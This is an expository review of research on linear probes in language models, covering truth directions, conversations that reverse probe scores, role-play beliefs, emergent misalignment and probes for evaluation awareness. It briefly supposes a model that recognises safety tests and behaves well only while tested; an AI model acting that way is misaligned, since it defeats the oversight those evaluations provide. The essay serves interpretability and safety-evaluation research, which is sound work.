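A prompt can change how a model processes a statement without changing the statement itself. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, focusing on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

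For simple facts, the directions of probes trained on the two prompts were almost at right angles. Probes at right angles can still both be accurate. For example, if true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both classify perfectly. It matters more whether a probe trained on one prompt works on the other, and those results were mixed. For facts about cities and their negations, scores dropped sharply at some layers but not at others. For statements that require counting, the gap between scores on the two prompts was large at every layer. Arithmetic probes got only somewhat worse.

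The prompts also ended in different tokens, one in a full stop and the other in a colon. Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a full stop and found much the same results in the layers where truth can be decoded. They also found that probes trained on differently worded questions were closely aligned with each other. Whether the prompt asks a question therefore seems to matter more than how the question is worded.

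Asking the model to judge the statement even improved some probes. A probe trained on two-step sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" transferred poorly to facts about cities when the statements stood alone, but it reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked for a judgement. Perhaps the question makes the model work out whether the statement is correct, as the instructions against myths may have done in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. If so, the question is relevant context even though it leaves the facts unchanged, because it affects whether there is a judgement for the probe to detect.

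The choice of layer matters as much as the prompt. Probes trained on affirmative facts about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0. They worked on negations only from the middle layers onwards. Poulis and colleagues measured the shares of truth-related variation that lie along a direction that reverses with "not" and along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 and 0.10. They were equal at layer 12, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. *Truth is Universal* analysed layer 12, so its finding that truth needs both directions may describe only one stage of the model's processing.

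No change of prompt fixed the probes' failures on harder statements. A probe trained on statements about whether two cities are in the same country scored 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether those statements were true. Judging a two-city statement takes only a simple comparison and no counting, so the first probe may have learned a direction that exists only for such comparisons.

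### A conversation that reverses the scores

The text changes discussed so far involve a sentence or two. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens over several exchanges between a user and a model, mostly with Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

They put yes-or-no questions to the model, filled in each answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a logistic regression on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and summarised its output as a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q before conversion to a probability, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the right and wrong answers, then

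margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where the sum runs over the questions. If the right answer to the sound question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores swap places, it subtracts 5.

In a first test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a few exchanges, the margin became negative even on basic science. The probe had apparently learned to identify the appropriate answer, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day conversations to the probe's training data, with answers still labelled by whether they were factually true. Von Klinski and colleagues later did much the same with their forced-opposite questions.

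The improved probe was then tested on two longer conversations. In one, the user and the model discussed whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Throughout both, the margins stayed positive on general questions but turned negative on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences). The chakra conversation is the clearer case, because people disagree less about whether a language model is a god than about whether it could be conscious.

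The researchers had replayed existing scripts of both conversations as if Gemma had taken part. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the results were similar. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Stories had a much weaker effect. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the scores very little, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more. The reversals were a little weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

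Steering was also unreliable, as the same vector sometimes changed the model's behaviour one way early in a conversation and the opposite way later. Lampinen and colleagues steered the model before it answered and probed it after an answer was in place, so the steering results don't show whether the model uses the direction the probe detected. They also tested only a few conversations, since each one needs its own set of questions.

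A truth probe used as an alarm may misclassify exactly the claims on which a conversation has gone wrong, even if it worked at the start of the conversation and still works on general facts.

### Did the model change its mind?

Suppose a probe gives "I am a god" a low score at the start of a conversation and a high one at the end. The model may now treat the claim as true, or it may still treat the claim as false but encode this along a different direction, so the probe's score is no longer accurate. It is also possible that the probe always detected something that usually accompanies truth, such as what the assistant would say at that point in the conversation, rather than truth itself.

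Refitting the probe helps test whether the encoding has changed, but the result depends on which statements we use. If we retrain on the disputed claims and label them according to the facts, we may find a new direction that matches our labels, whatever the model's stance. A better test would retrain the probe on undisputed facts at the end of the conversation and then apply it to "I am a god". Lampinen and colleagues' results make a general change of encoding unlikely, because the old direction still worked on general facts.

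The remaining explanations are that the model changed its stance or that the probe detects something else. Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the model is playing a role and its knowledge hasn't changed. The swings in the scripted argument support this view, since it would be odd for a model's beliefs to change with every speaker. But then the probe detects what is true according to the current role, which is a form of aliasing. An assistant that thinks it is a god presumably still knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so the role and the facts agree on every general question used in training. The opposite-day examples don't separate the role from the facts either, because someone who answers in opposites for a game still knows the right answers.

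Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to measure this directly. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B take on the personas of ten historical figures and five typical members of past societies. For each persona, they wrote 120 false claims that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. If a probe detects only truth, its scores for the two groups should move together when the model takes on a persona.

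They put the scores on a common scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1:

calibrated score = (score − mean of false) / (mean of true − mean of false).

With means of −4 and 6, for example, a claim that scores −3.5 has a calibrated score of 0.05.

Prompts and examples in the context made the models speak in character with little change in these scores. The researchers also trained some models in three ways. The lightest used 300 question-and-answer examples written in character. "Character training" taught a model to prefer responses that fit a written description of the persona's voice and worldview, and then to describe itself as that character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. In the behavioural tests, they put a false claim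 in the model's mouth and then challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Rise in calibrated score | Claim defended | Claim used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

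The first two rows suggest that a model can learn to talk like Darwin without adopting his beliefs, and that deeper training may begin to change the model's own. But the probe scores and behavioural results rank the methods differently. Character training made the model slightly more willing to defend its claims than emergent misalignment did, but raised the probe's score less than half as much. The last row also involves different claims. Its probe result is for falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them, while the behavioural tests seem to cover 13 categories of claims, some of them harmless.

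Changing a model's weights might also change how it encodes truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on ordinary facts for every model whose weights had changed. This precaution was sensible, because emergent misalignment had turned Llama's truth direction considerably (the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was about 0.58, where 1 means no change). The original probe showed a rise at least as large as the new probe did, so a change of encoding can't explain the result.

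Sturgeon and colleagues had less success in ruling out that their probes measure something other than belief. With every method of creating a persona, the scores shifted in favour of falsehoods the person would have believed, compared with those the person would have rejected. This happened for all 15 personas with prompts and with the 300 examples, and for 14 of 15 with character training. The model may have partly adopted Darwin's view of the aether, for example. But putting Darwin in the prompt also makes a sentence endorsing the aether more likely to come next than a falsehood he would have rejected, so a probe that responded partly to likely text would show the same shift. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence.

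Llama's scores before any training support the same conclusion. After training on examples in character, the claims that people in the past believed had a calibrated score of 0.43. Training had raised this score by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 beforehand, well above the score of the average false statement. Perhaps the model is less certain that the aether doesn't exist than that Paris isn't in Peru. Or perhaps the probe gives higher scores to any claim that many people have written down as true.

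The two role-play studies also disagree on the main question of how much role-play changes probe scores. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversed scores to role-play, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues find that role-play barely changes them. The studies differ in their models, probe training data and claims, and Lampinen and colleagues asked about the model itself rather than about nineteenth-century physics. The choice of probe alone could also matter a great deal, as it did for von Klinski and colleagues' role-playing characters. The position of the claim is probably not the reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues mostly put it in the user's message but report similar results when it is in the model's own reply. Running both studies' probes on the same conversations, with false claims that the character would accept and others that it would reject, would show whether the disagreement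 comes from the models or from the probes.

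## How much of a probe score comes from the prompt rather than the model?

The most detailed measurements of the prompt's effect on probe scores come from probes for test awareness, which are meant to show whether a model registers that a prompt is part of a test rather than ordinary use (deployment). A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only while the test lasts. Unlike most truth probes, these are usually trained on a separate set of texts rather than on the prompts later used to evaluate them. Researchers write these texts themselves, some announcing a test and some not, and the method doesn't specify the wording.

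### From two averages to one score

As in a mass-mean probe, the direction at each layer ℓ is a difference between two averages:

v_ℓ = mean a_ℓ(test framing) − mean a_ℓ(deployment framing).

To score a new prompt, researchers project the activation at each token onto v_ℓ and average the results. The usual test set is a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset with 400 prompts, half labelled as tests and half as deployment. Studies that compare models often summarise all layers in one number,

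score = max over ℓ of |AUROC_ℓ − 0.5|.

If a model had three layers with AUROCs of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.62, its score would be 0.20, which comes from the second layer, the one that ranks the prompts in the wrong order.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the score rises with model size as a power law. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend, citing reports that benchmark questions had leaked into Qwen's training data.

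*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such trend in 11 models, six of them from Qwen. The best layer's AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest Gemma 2 model to 0.586 in the largest. In the Qwen2.5 series, it moved up and down between 0.690 and 0.792 and was lowest in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Manek also found that the best layer is near the end of most small models and near the start of the largest Qwen models, and suggests that larger models may represent the test context more abstractly. I think the 14-billion-parameter Qwen points to a simpler explanation. Its best layer is apparently the first of 48, and Manek records activations before each layer's attention, so each activation there is just the model's fixed vector for a single token. The direction comes from the tokens for answer letters, so it could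 contain only the difference between letters such as "A" and "B", yet it reached an AUROC of 0.754.

### Benchmark layout or test context?

Test prompts tend to look different from users' requests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, from March 2026, separates layout from context with four groups of prompts. The last two columns give the share that a linear probe on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests:

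| Prompts | Layout | Context | Usual training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | benchmark | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | casual | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests to a chatbot | casual | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | benchmark | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual training set contains only the first and third groups, in which layout and context always agree. A probe trained on them classified prompts by layout when the two disagreed. Length can't explain this, because the study matched the two training groups for length. Tone can't explain it either, because the probe still classified almost all users' requests as deployment after they were rewritten in formal academic language with the same layout.

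Mixed training used all four groups, and the paper concludes that the probe then learned the context. But the labels still match the source of the text, because all the "test" text comes from benchmarks and all the "deployment" text began as user requests. The opening line of an everyday dialogue contains little evidence of a test, so a score of 100% on those lines suggests that the probe was detecting the collection they came from. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, as a test, although researchers use both to test models.

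The study covers only linear probes on this one model, but it shows that high probe accuracy after the usual training is poor evidence of test awareness in this model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used the same four groups to measure how well 32 models could tell tests from deployment when asked, and the best AUROC was only 0.622.

### One test framing, three conclusions

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of telling a model that it is in a test and six ways of telling it that it is in normal use. He paired each test framing with each normal-use framing and placed the 36 pairs around identical task texts, so any difference between the resulting probe directions had to come from the framing.

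The main series consists of four Qwen2.5 models. The table shows what happened when Noël kept one test framing, in which human supervisors watch a monitored trial, and changed only the deployment framing:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a commercial application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
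| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlation uses the logarithm of the number of parameters. A researcher could conclude from the first row that test awareness grows with model size and from the last row that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94.

A correlation over four models exaggerates small differences. The −0.82 comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score. Each of the six test framings produced both signs, depending on the deployment framing, but this proves little, as Noël himself points out. If each sign were a coin flip, one framing would show both signs in six tries with probability 1 − 2(1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.97, and all six would do so with probability about 0.83.

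His better evidence comes from splitting the 400 test prompts into random halves and calculating each framing pair's slope on both. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, and the standard correction gives

2 × 0.776 / (1 + 0.776) = 0.874

for the full set. The slopes therefore aren't just noise from the choice of test prompts. But both halves use the same four models, so the result doesn't show that a framing pair would produce the same slope in four others.

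### Different framings, different directions

Noël also compared the directions in ten models from four families. Two directions built from the same framing pair but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different framing pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68°.

The design almost guarantees the first number. Each task text occurs in both framings, so most of its contribution cancels when we subtract one average from the other. A single text was enough to recover a direction with a cosine of 0.99. A single one of Manek's question pairs, which vary more in wording, gave only 0.14.

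The 0.37 is an average over pairs that partly overlap. Each framing pair shares its test framing with 5 of the other 35 pairs and its deployment framing with another 5. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variation in direction to something common to all pairs, 39.9% to the test framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. From these shares we would expect an average cosine of

0.273 + (5/35) × 0.399 + (5/35) × 0.315 = 0.375,

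which matches the measured value. Two pairs with no framing in common should therefore have a cosine of only about 0.27. That is still well above the value near zero expected for two random directions in so many dimensions. The common part could be a representation of being tested, but it could also reflect words that the test framings share.

### Measuring how much belongs to the model

Noël's main tool is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on how they are taken. Suppose two teachers mark essays by two pupils. If one teacher gives them 6 and 8 and the other gives 4 and 6, the second teacher is stricter, but both rank the second pupil higher. If the second teacher gives 8 and 6 instead, the pupils have the same average, and their ranking depends entirely on the teacher. In the theory's terms, this is an interaction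 between pupil and teacher.

In Noël's study, the models take the place of the pupils and the framing pairs that of the teachers. The test prompts are a further source of variation, like essay topics. The generalizability coefficient estimates how well scores would rank the models if someone repeated the study with new framings and new test prompts:

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)).

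Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw the interaction between model and framing pair, σ²_mi the interaction between model and test prompts, and σ²_res the remaining variance. The study averages over k framing pairs and n blocks of test prompts. A coefficient of 1 means the ranking of models is perfectly repeatable, and 0 means the scores don't help predict which model would score higher.

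The model accounts for only 0.8% of the total variance. Working back from Noël's coefficients gives about 36.5% for the interaction with framing, 2.7% for the interaction with test prompts and 24% for the remainder. (The rest of the variance affects all models alike.) The numbers fit if n = 4, the number of blocks into which he divided the test prompts. With one framing pair,

Eρ² = 0.8 / (0.8 + 36.5 + 2.7/4 + 24/4) ≈ 0.018.

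Collecting more test prompts would hardly improve the benchmark. Even with unlimited test prompts, which make the last two terms vanish, the coefficient rises only to 0.8/37.3 ≈ 0.021. With unlimited framing pairs and the original test prompts, it rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 2.7/4), or 0.541 in Noël's unrounded calculation.

The same problem is visible without any statistical modelling, because the ranking of the models changes with the framing pair. The smallest Qwen model ranked first with 11 of the pairs and the largest with 14.

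Noël's 36 pairs combine the same six test framings with the same six deployment framings, so they aren't independent. When he averaged over all the pairs and accounted for this reuse, the coefficient was 0.257. Treating the pairs as independent would have given 0.629.

The coefficient measures how well the probes distinguish between models. Four sizes of Qwen2.5 may not differ much, in which case even probes that detect test framing well would get a low coefficient. Averaged over all framings, the four models' scores differ by at most 0.023, while the scores that Manek published for them differ by 0.102.

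### Choices that papers leave out

A researcher who follows a method's published description still has to decide which layers to include, whether to drop the start-of-text token, and how to treat blank tokens and long prompts. Noël wrote 12 versions of the method that all fit the description. In an analysis that included these versions, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

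During the project, a file conversion changed the invisible characters that end each line, which altered the tokens and reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results. Chaudhary and colleagues had also noticed that the score of GPT-OSS-20B depended on the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins. The developers' default template gave a much higher peak score than two alternatives.

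The 27.5% depends on which versions Noël wrote, so it doesn't measure how much research groups differ in practice. But Manek's published code contains two ways of arranging the prompt and no record of which one produced the results.

### How well does a random direction do?

Random directions scored close to 0.5 in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports the same at every layer. But random directions should average about 0.5 however easy the prompts are to tell apart, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either.

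The folded score |AUROC − 0.5| counts both as 0.2. A fair baseline must therefore fold the scores and pick the best layer in the same way. Noël explains why even random directions then do well. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two groups of prompts, Σ the covariance within a group and d the number of dimensions. A random direction captures about |δ|²/d of the squared difference and tr(Σ)/d of the variance. The d cancels, leaving

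AUROC ≈ Φ(√(|δ|² / tr(Σ)) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio of just 0.06 between |δ|² and tr(Σ) is enough for an AUROC of 0.57. Noël's measurements came out slightly higher, with an average of about 0.60 at a single layer, before choosing the best one.

He also used random labels. The published direction averages the differences a_i − b_i between the activations for the two answers to each question. The control flips the sign of each difference at random:

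d = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i), with s_i = +1 or −1.

Building a probe's direction from random labels adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task to a probe without training. This control is more informative than shuffling the labels used to score a probe, because the test prompts keep their real labels and differences in their wording can still raise the control's score.

Noël compared four of Manek's published scores with this control under two prompt arrangements. The control's scores were between 70% and 116% of the published ones. Manek's score of 0.211 for the smallest Qwen model is clearly above the control's 0.148 under one arrangement but only slightly above its 0.206 under the other. No model beat the control by two standard deviations under both arrangements. Nguyen and colleagues' AUROC of 0.816 would look stronger by this standard, although Noël tested only much smaller models.

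High random scores are easy to explain on this test set, because its test prompts are multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, while its deployment prompts are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993, relying on "choice" and "would" to identify test prompts and "write" and "message" to identify deployment prompts. Unlike the probes, it was trained on the test set's labels, so its score isn't directly comparable with theirs.

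*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* trained probes on prompts from this test set. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded prompts, although Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to 0.338. The paper concludes that the internal representation survives rewording. But a paraphrased question about the model's situation still differs in vocabulary from a request to write a message, so the probes may have kept relying on that difference. Applying a word-count classifier to the reworded prompts would test this.

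### Objections and replies

The obvious weakness of Noël's study is that its main figures rest on four models from one family. He repeated the experiment on two other series:

| Series | Models | Range of correlations with size | Positive | Model's share of variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
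| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The coefficient for Qwen2.5 is lower than 0.018 because the table uses a different convention, apparently a single block of test prompts. In every series, the correlation could take either sign, and the interaction between model and framing was larger than the differences between models. But the model's share varied sixteenfold, so the 0.8% shouldn't be treated as a general estimate. Most correlations were also positive in all three series, so a weak real trend with size is possible.

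A second objection is that Noël designed the framings himself and may have made them unusually diverse. He replies that the correlations reported by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall within his range. This is a weak defence, because that range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and includes almost every possible correlation. The framings in the table above are better evidence, since a researcher could plausibly have written any of them.

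Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two earlier studies to their prompts, which seems wrong because both describe building their directions from the same published set of 203 question pairs, which came from Nguyen and colleagues' project. The disagreement more likely arises because the studies used mostly different models, or from details such as the chat template. Noël could make only a limited check of Chaudhary and colleagues' trend with model size. The trend held, with its correlation falling from 0.600 to 0.561 after correcting for the choice of the best layer.

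The study is a single-author preprint, and Noël used an AI research agent throughout the analysis. He has published his code and discloses that he once changed a threshold after seeing the results, which reversed his conclusion about whether the framing determines the slope. He now bases that conclusion only on the corrected correlation of 0.874 between the slopes. Other researchers should still repeat the study with framings collected from several groups.

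### Does matching the prompts solve the problem?

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also from August 2026, controls the wording of its contrast more carefully. It uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which differ only in words that indicate a test or deployment, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". The paper argues that superficial features are therefore unlikely to dominate the resulting direction. It reports an AUROC above 0.7 for directions built this way in each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

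Matching improves the direction by removing differences in length and topic, but it can't show whether another matched contrast, such as "exam" and "customer request", would give the same direction. Noël's task texts were perfectly matched, and his directions still depended on the framing. His framings were whole paragraphs with different details, though. Shorter and more closely matched framings might give more similar directions, but neither study tested this.

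The scoring prompts weren't matched either. They came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and the two datasets differ in topic, style and length. A direction that overlaps with any of these features can separate the datasets by that feature, even if it was built from perfectly matched pairs.

Steering provides some evidence that the matched direction is related to tests. Pushing activations towards the "evaluator" side made three of the four models tested talk more about being evaluated. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Any direction derived from the word "evaluator" would probably have some effect like this, whether or not the model normally uses that direction to recognise tests.

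Results for the largest model, Nemotron3-49B, depended on where the researchers applied the probe. At the last token, the probe worked only in the earliest layers. When they averaged over all tokens, the middle layers separated the two groups, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, which is below chance. A cut-off chosen on questions about mathematics and common misconceptions classified the honesty prompts the wrong way round. All three sets of questions are benchmarks, so a probe that detected tests in general should have put them on the same side of the cut-off.

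## How should a belief probe be tested?

No single control rules out every rival explanation for a high probe score, so a convincing study has to combine several controls. Suppose a researcher uses an open model with 32 layers to test whether a probe can read a character's belief in 400 short stories. The study and its results are invented.

### Writing the stories

One prompt reads: "Omar saw his keys in the drawer before he went out. The keys are in the basket now. Statement: The keys are in the drawer." The label is "true" if Omar would agree with the statement, as he would here. The researcher varies four things independently:

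- where Omar saw the keys (belief)
- where they are now (reality)
- which of the two sentences comes first
- whether the statement contains "not"

This gives 16 combinations, with 25 stories for each. The stories come from 20 templates, such as a moved object, a swapped drink or a rescheduled meeting. Each template has five sets of names and objects, and each set gives four stories, one for every combination of belief and reality. Sentence order and "not" rotate across the sets. The table shows how often some simple rules would get the label right:

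| Answer "true" if ... | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Omar saw the keys in the place the statement names | 50% |
| the keys are now in the place the statement names | 50% |
| the story mentions that place last | 50% |
| the statement has no "not" | 50% |
| the statement is correct | 50% |
| the statement fits the last place mentioned | 75% |
| the statement fits what Omar saw | 100% |

No single cue predicts the label, but a rule that combines the last place mentioned with the word "not" is right in 75% of the stories. The rule is always right when the sentence about Omar comes last, and right half the time when that sentence comes first. The researcher should therefore report accuracy separately for the two orders, as Steele and colleagues did. The best test is the 100 stories in which Omar is wrong and the sentence about reality comes last, because the rule gets all of them wrong.

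The statement omits the opening "Omar thinks" because an ordinary truth probe would score 100% with it. But without those words the model has less need to infer Omar's view, so a low score would be hard to interpret. The templates also vary how the character learns something (seeing it, hearing it, reading a label), so the probe can't rely on the word "saw".

Before training any probes, the researcher should ask the model where each character would look and score the answers separately for true and false beliefs. A model that always names the real location gets half of the answers right without tracking anyone's belief.

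### Splitting by template

A random split would put some of Omar's four stories in the training set and others in the test set. Yen (2026) measured the effect of this problem in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, where the training data came in pairs of two versions of one example with opposite labels. With a random split, a probe at layer 8 had an accuracy of 0.244, because many test examples were near-copies of training examples with the other label. When Yen kept both versions in the same set, accuracy was 0.56.

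The way data is split into training and test sets can also inflate a probe's score. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models long sequences from random processes with hidden states, and probed for the probability of each state given the sequence so far. Neighbouring positions have similar probabilities, so a random split puts near-copies of the test positions in the training set. This made little difference across 240 combinations of model and process, where the median share of variance explained was 0.986 with a random split and 0.976 on new sequences. But for one slowly changing process, it fell from 0.88 to 0.74.

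In the Omar study, the researcher holds out four whole templates at a time and trains a probe on the other 16. After five rounds, every story has a prediction from a probe that never saw its template. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly holds out one type of setting at a time, such as a company or a laboratory, in stories about blame. It runs the Chinese and English stories separately so that a translation of a test story can't end up in the training set.

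Holding out whole datasets is a stricter test still. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect probes, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across folds in ordinary cross-validation. When the study held out each of 29 datasets in turn, the standard deviation rose to 0.25–0.30. Only seven of those datasets contain both classes, which probably explains part of the spread, because a misplaced threshold can misclassify nearly all of a one-class dataset.

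### Choosing the layer and the token

Within each round, the researcher trains on 12 of the 16 templates and uses the other four to choose a layer and a token. She then retrains the chosen probe on all 16 and scores the held-out templates once. Otherwise she might pick a probe that scored well by chance, a risk that grows with the number of probes tried. Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes, from six datasets and 80 layers.

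Choosing the layer this way is fair, but it doesn't guarantee a good layer. Yen's study altered a year in each biography and had a model split the biographies into separate claims. The probe was meant to detect when the model restored the true year instead of copying the altered one. Its AUROC was 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22. Two standard selection rules selected layer 20, where the AUROC was 0.63. The rules used data from a different task, so the problem should be smaller with the Omar stories, but the researcher should still publish the scores for every layer she tried.

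Leaving out the first and last layers, which often behave oddly, might make comparisons between models either better or worse. Noël had planned to recommend it but changed his mind after testing it on new framings.

The token needs a description that works for every model, such as "the full stop of the statement". "Third from the end" doesn't work because, as Jayabahu points out, chat formats end in different numbers of fixed tokens. So the same position can hold a different kind of token in Llama than in Gemma.

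### Three comparisons for the score

The shuffled control repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, with labels shuffled within each set of four stories. It is mainly used to detect leaks and calculate a p-value, since any procedure without leaks should average 50% on balanced shuffled labels. *The Model's Tell* (2026) treats AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.52 on shuffled labels as confirmation that its probes hadn't memorised particular examples, but this control can't show that.

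If b of m shuffles score at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1000 = 0.001, because the real labels count as one of the possible arrangements. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that if the real labels aren't counted, a geneticist who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each will get a p-value of exactly zero for about 30 of them even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple tests can remove these.

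The number of shuffles matters most when a researcher tests every layer separately. For 32 tests, the standard Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016, which takes at least 639 shuffles. Yen used 100 shuffled probes for 21 layers and notes that this was too few to give a significant result. In the Omar study, choosing the layer is part of the procedure, so there is only one test.

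The shuffles also take the most computation. If the researcher tries every fourth layer, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does, and two tokens, each round needs 16 probes to choose the layer and token, plus one final probe. Five rounds need 85 probes, so the real labels and 999 shuffles need 85,000. This is manageable because each probe is a logistic regression on at most 320 stories.

The text-only classifier uses the same labels and split as the probe. It should have a weak version that uses only word counts and a stronger one that also uses a feature for whether the statement fits the last place mentioned. The weak version should score about 50% and the stronger one about 75%, so a probe accuracy of 80% is much less impressive when compared with the stronger version.

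Random directions show how far an arbitrary direction's AUROC can be from 0.5 on these stories. The ten random directions per layer in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* stayed close to 0.5, but in Yen's study, 95% of random directions at layer 28 scored between 0.09 and 0.91, so even an AUROC of 0.90 would have been within the random range. The spread depends on the activations and the test texts, so each study has to measure its own. Ten random directions are too few for a significance test, because even a probe that beats all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09.

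Whether a probe beats random directions can depend on how the directions are drawn. Yen's probe beat them only at layer 28, and only when they were equally likely to point anywhere or followed the variation in the probe's training data. When they followed the variation in the test activations, the probe did not significantly beat them at any layer. The researcher should use this stricter test, with 999 random directions.

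### Ten wordings and a hundred scores

The researcher next writes ten versions of the prompt that leave the labels unchanged. One might replace "Statement" with "Claim", another might open with a remark about the weather, and a third might contain a typo. The model has to process 4,000 prompts once, and training and testing the probes then takes little compute. She trains a probe on each wording and tests it on all ten, always on held-out templates. Of the resulting 100 scores, ten come from refitted probes and 90 from frozen ones. Testing every pairing also shows whether it matters which wording a frozen probe was trained on.

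She should publish all 100. Suppose ten wordings each have a true accuracy of 80%, measured with a standard error of 2 points. If their errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would average about 83%. The errors are partly shared because the wordings are tested on the same stories, so the bias would be smaller, but it would still inflate the accuracy of the wording she reports.

### How certain is 80%?

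The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% on 400 items, this is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02,

or 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 84%. That interval lies entirely above the 75% rule.

But the 400 stories aren't independent. If the model misunderstands the template about rescheduled meetings, the probe may fail on all 20 of its stories. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that adds the correlations within each group to the usual variance. When every template has 20 stories and any two stories from the same template have a correlation of ρ, it becomes

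standard error = 0.02 × √(1 + 19ρ).

| Correlation within a template | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 400 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 points | 205 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 points | 83 |
| 1 | 8.9 points | 20 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the 95% interval is roughly 71% to 89%, so the probe may be no better than the 75% rule. Miller found that correcting for such correlation multiplied the standard errors on three common language model tests by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations, but if the templates are equal in size, a researcher can also calculate the accuracy for each of the 20 templates and divide the standard deviation of those accuracies by √20 to get the standard error.

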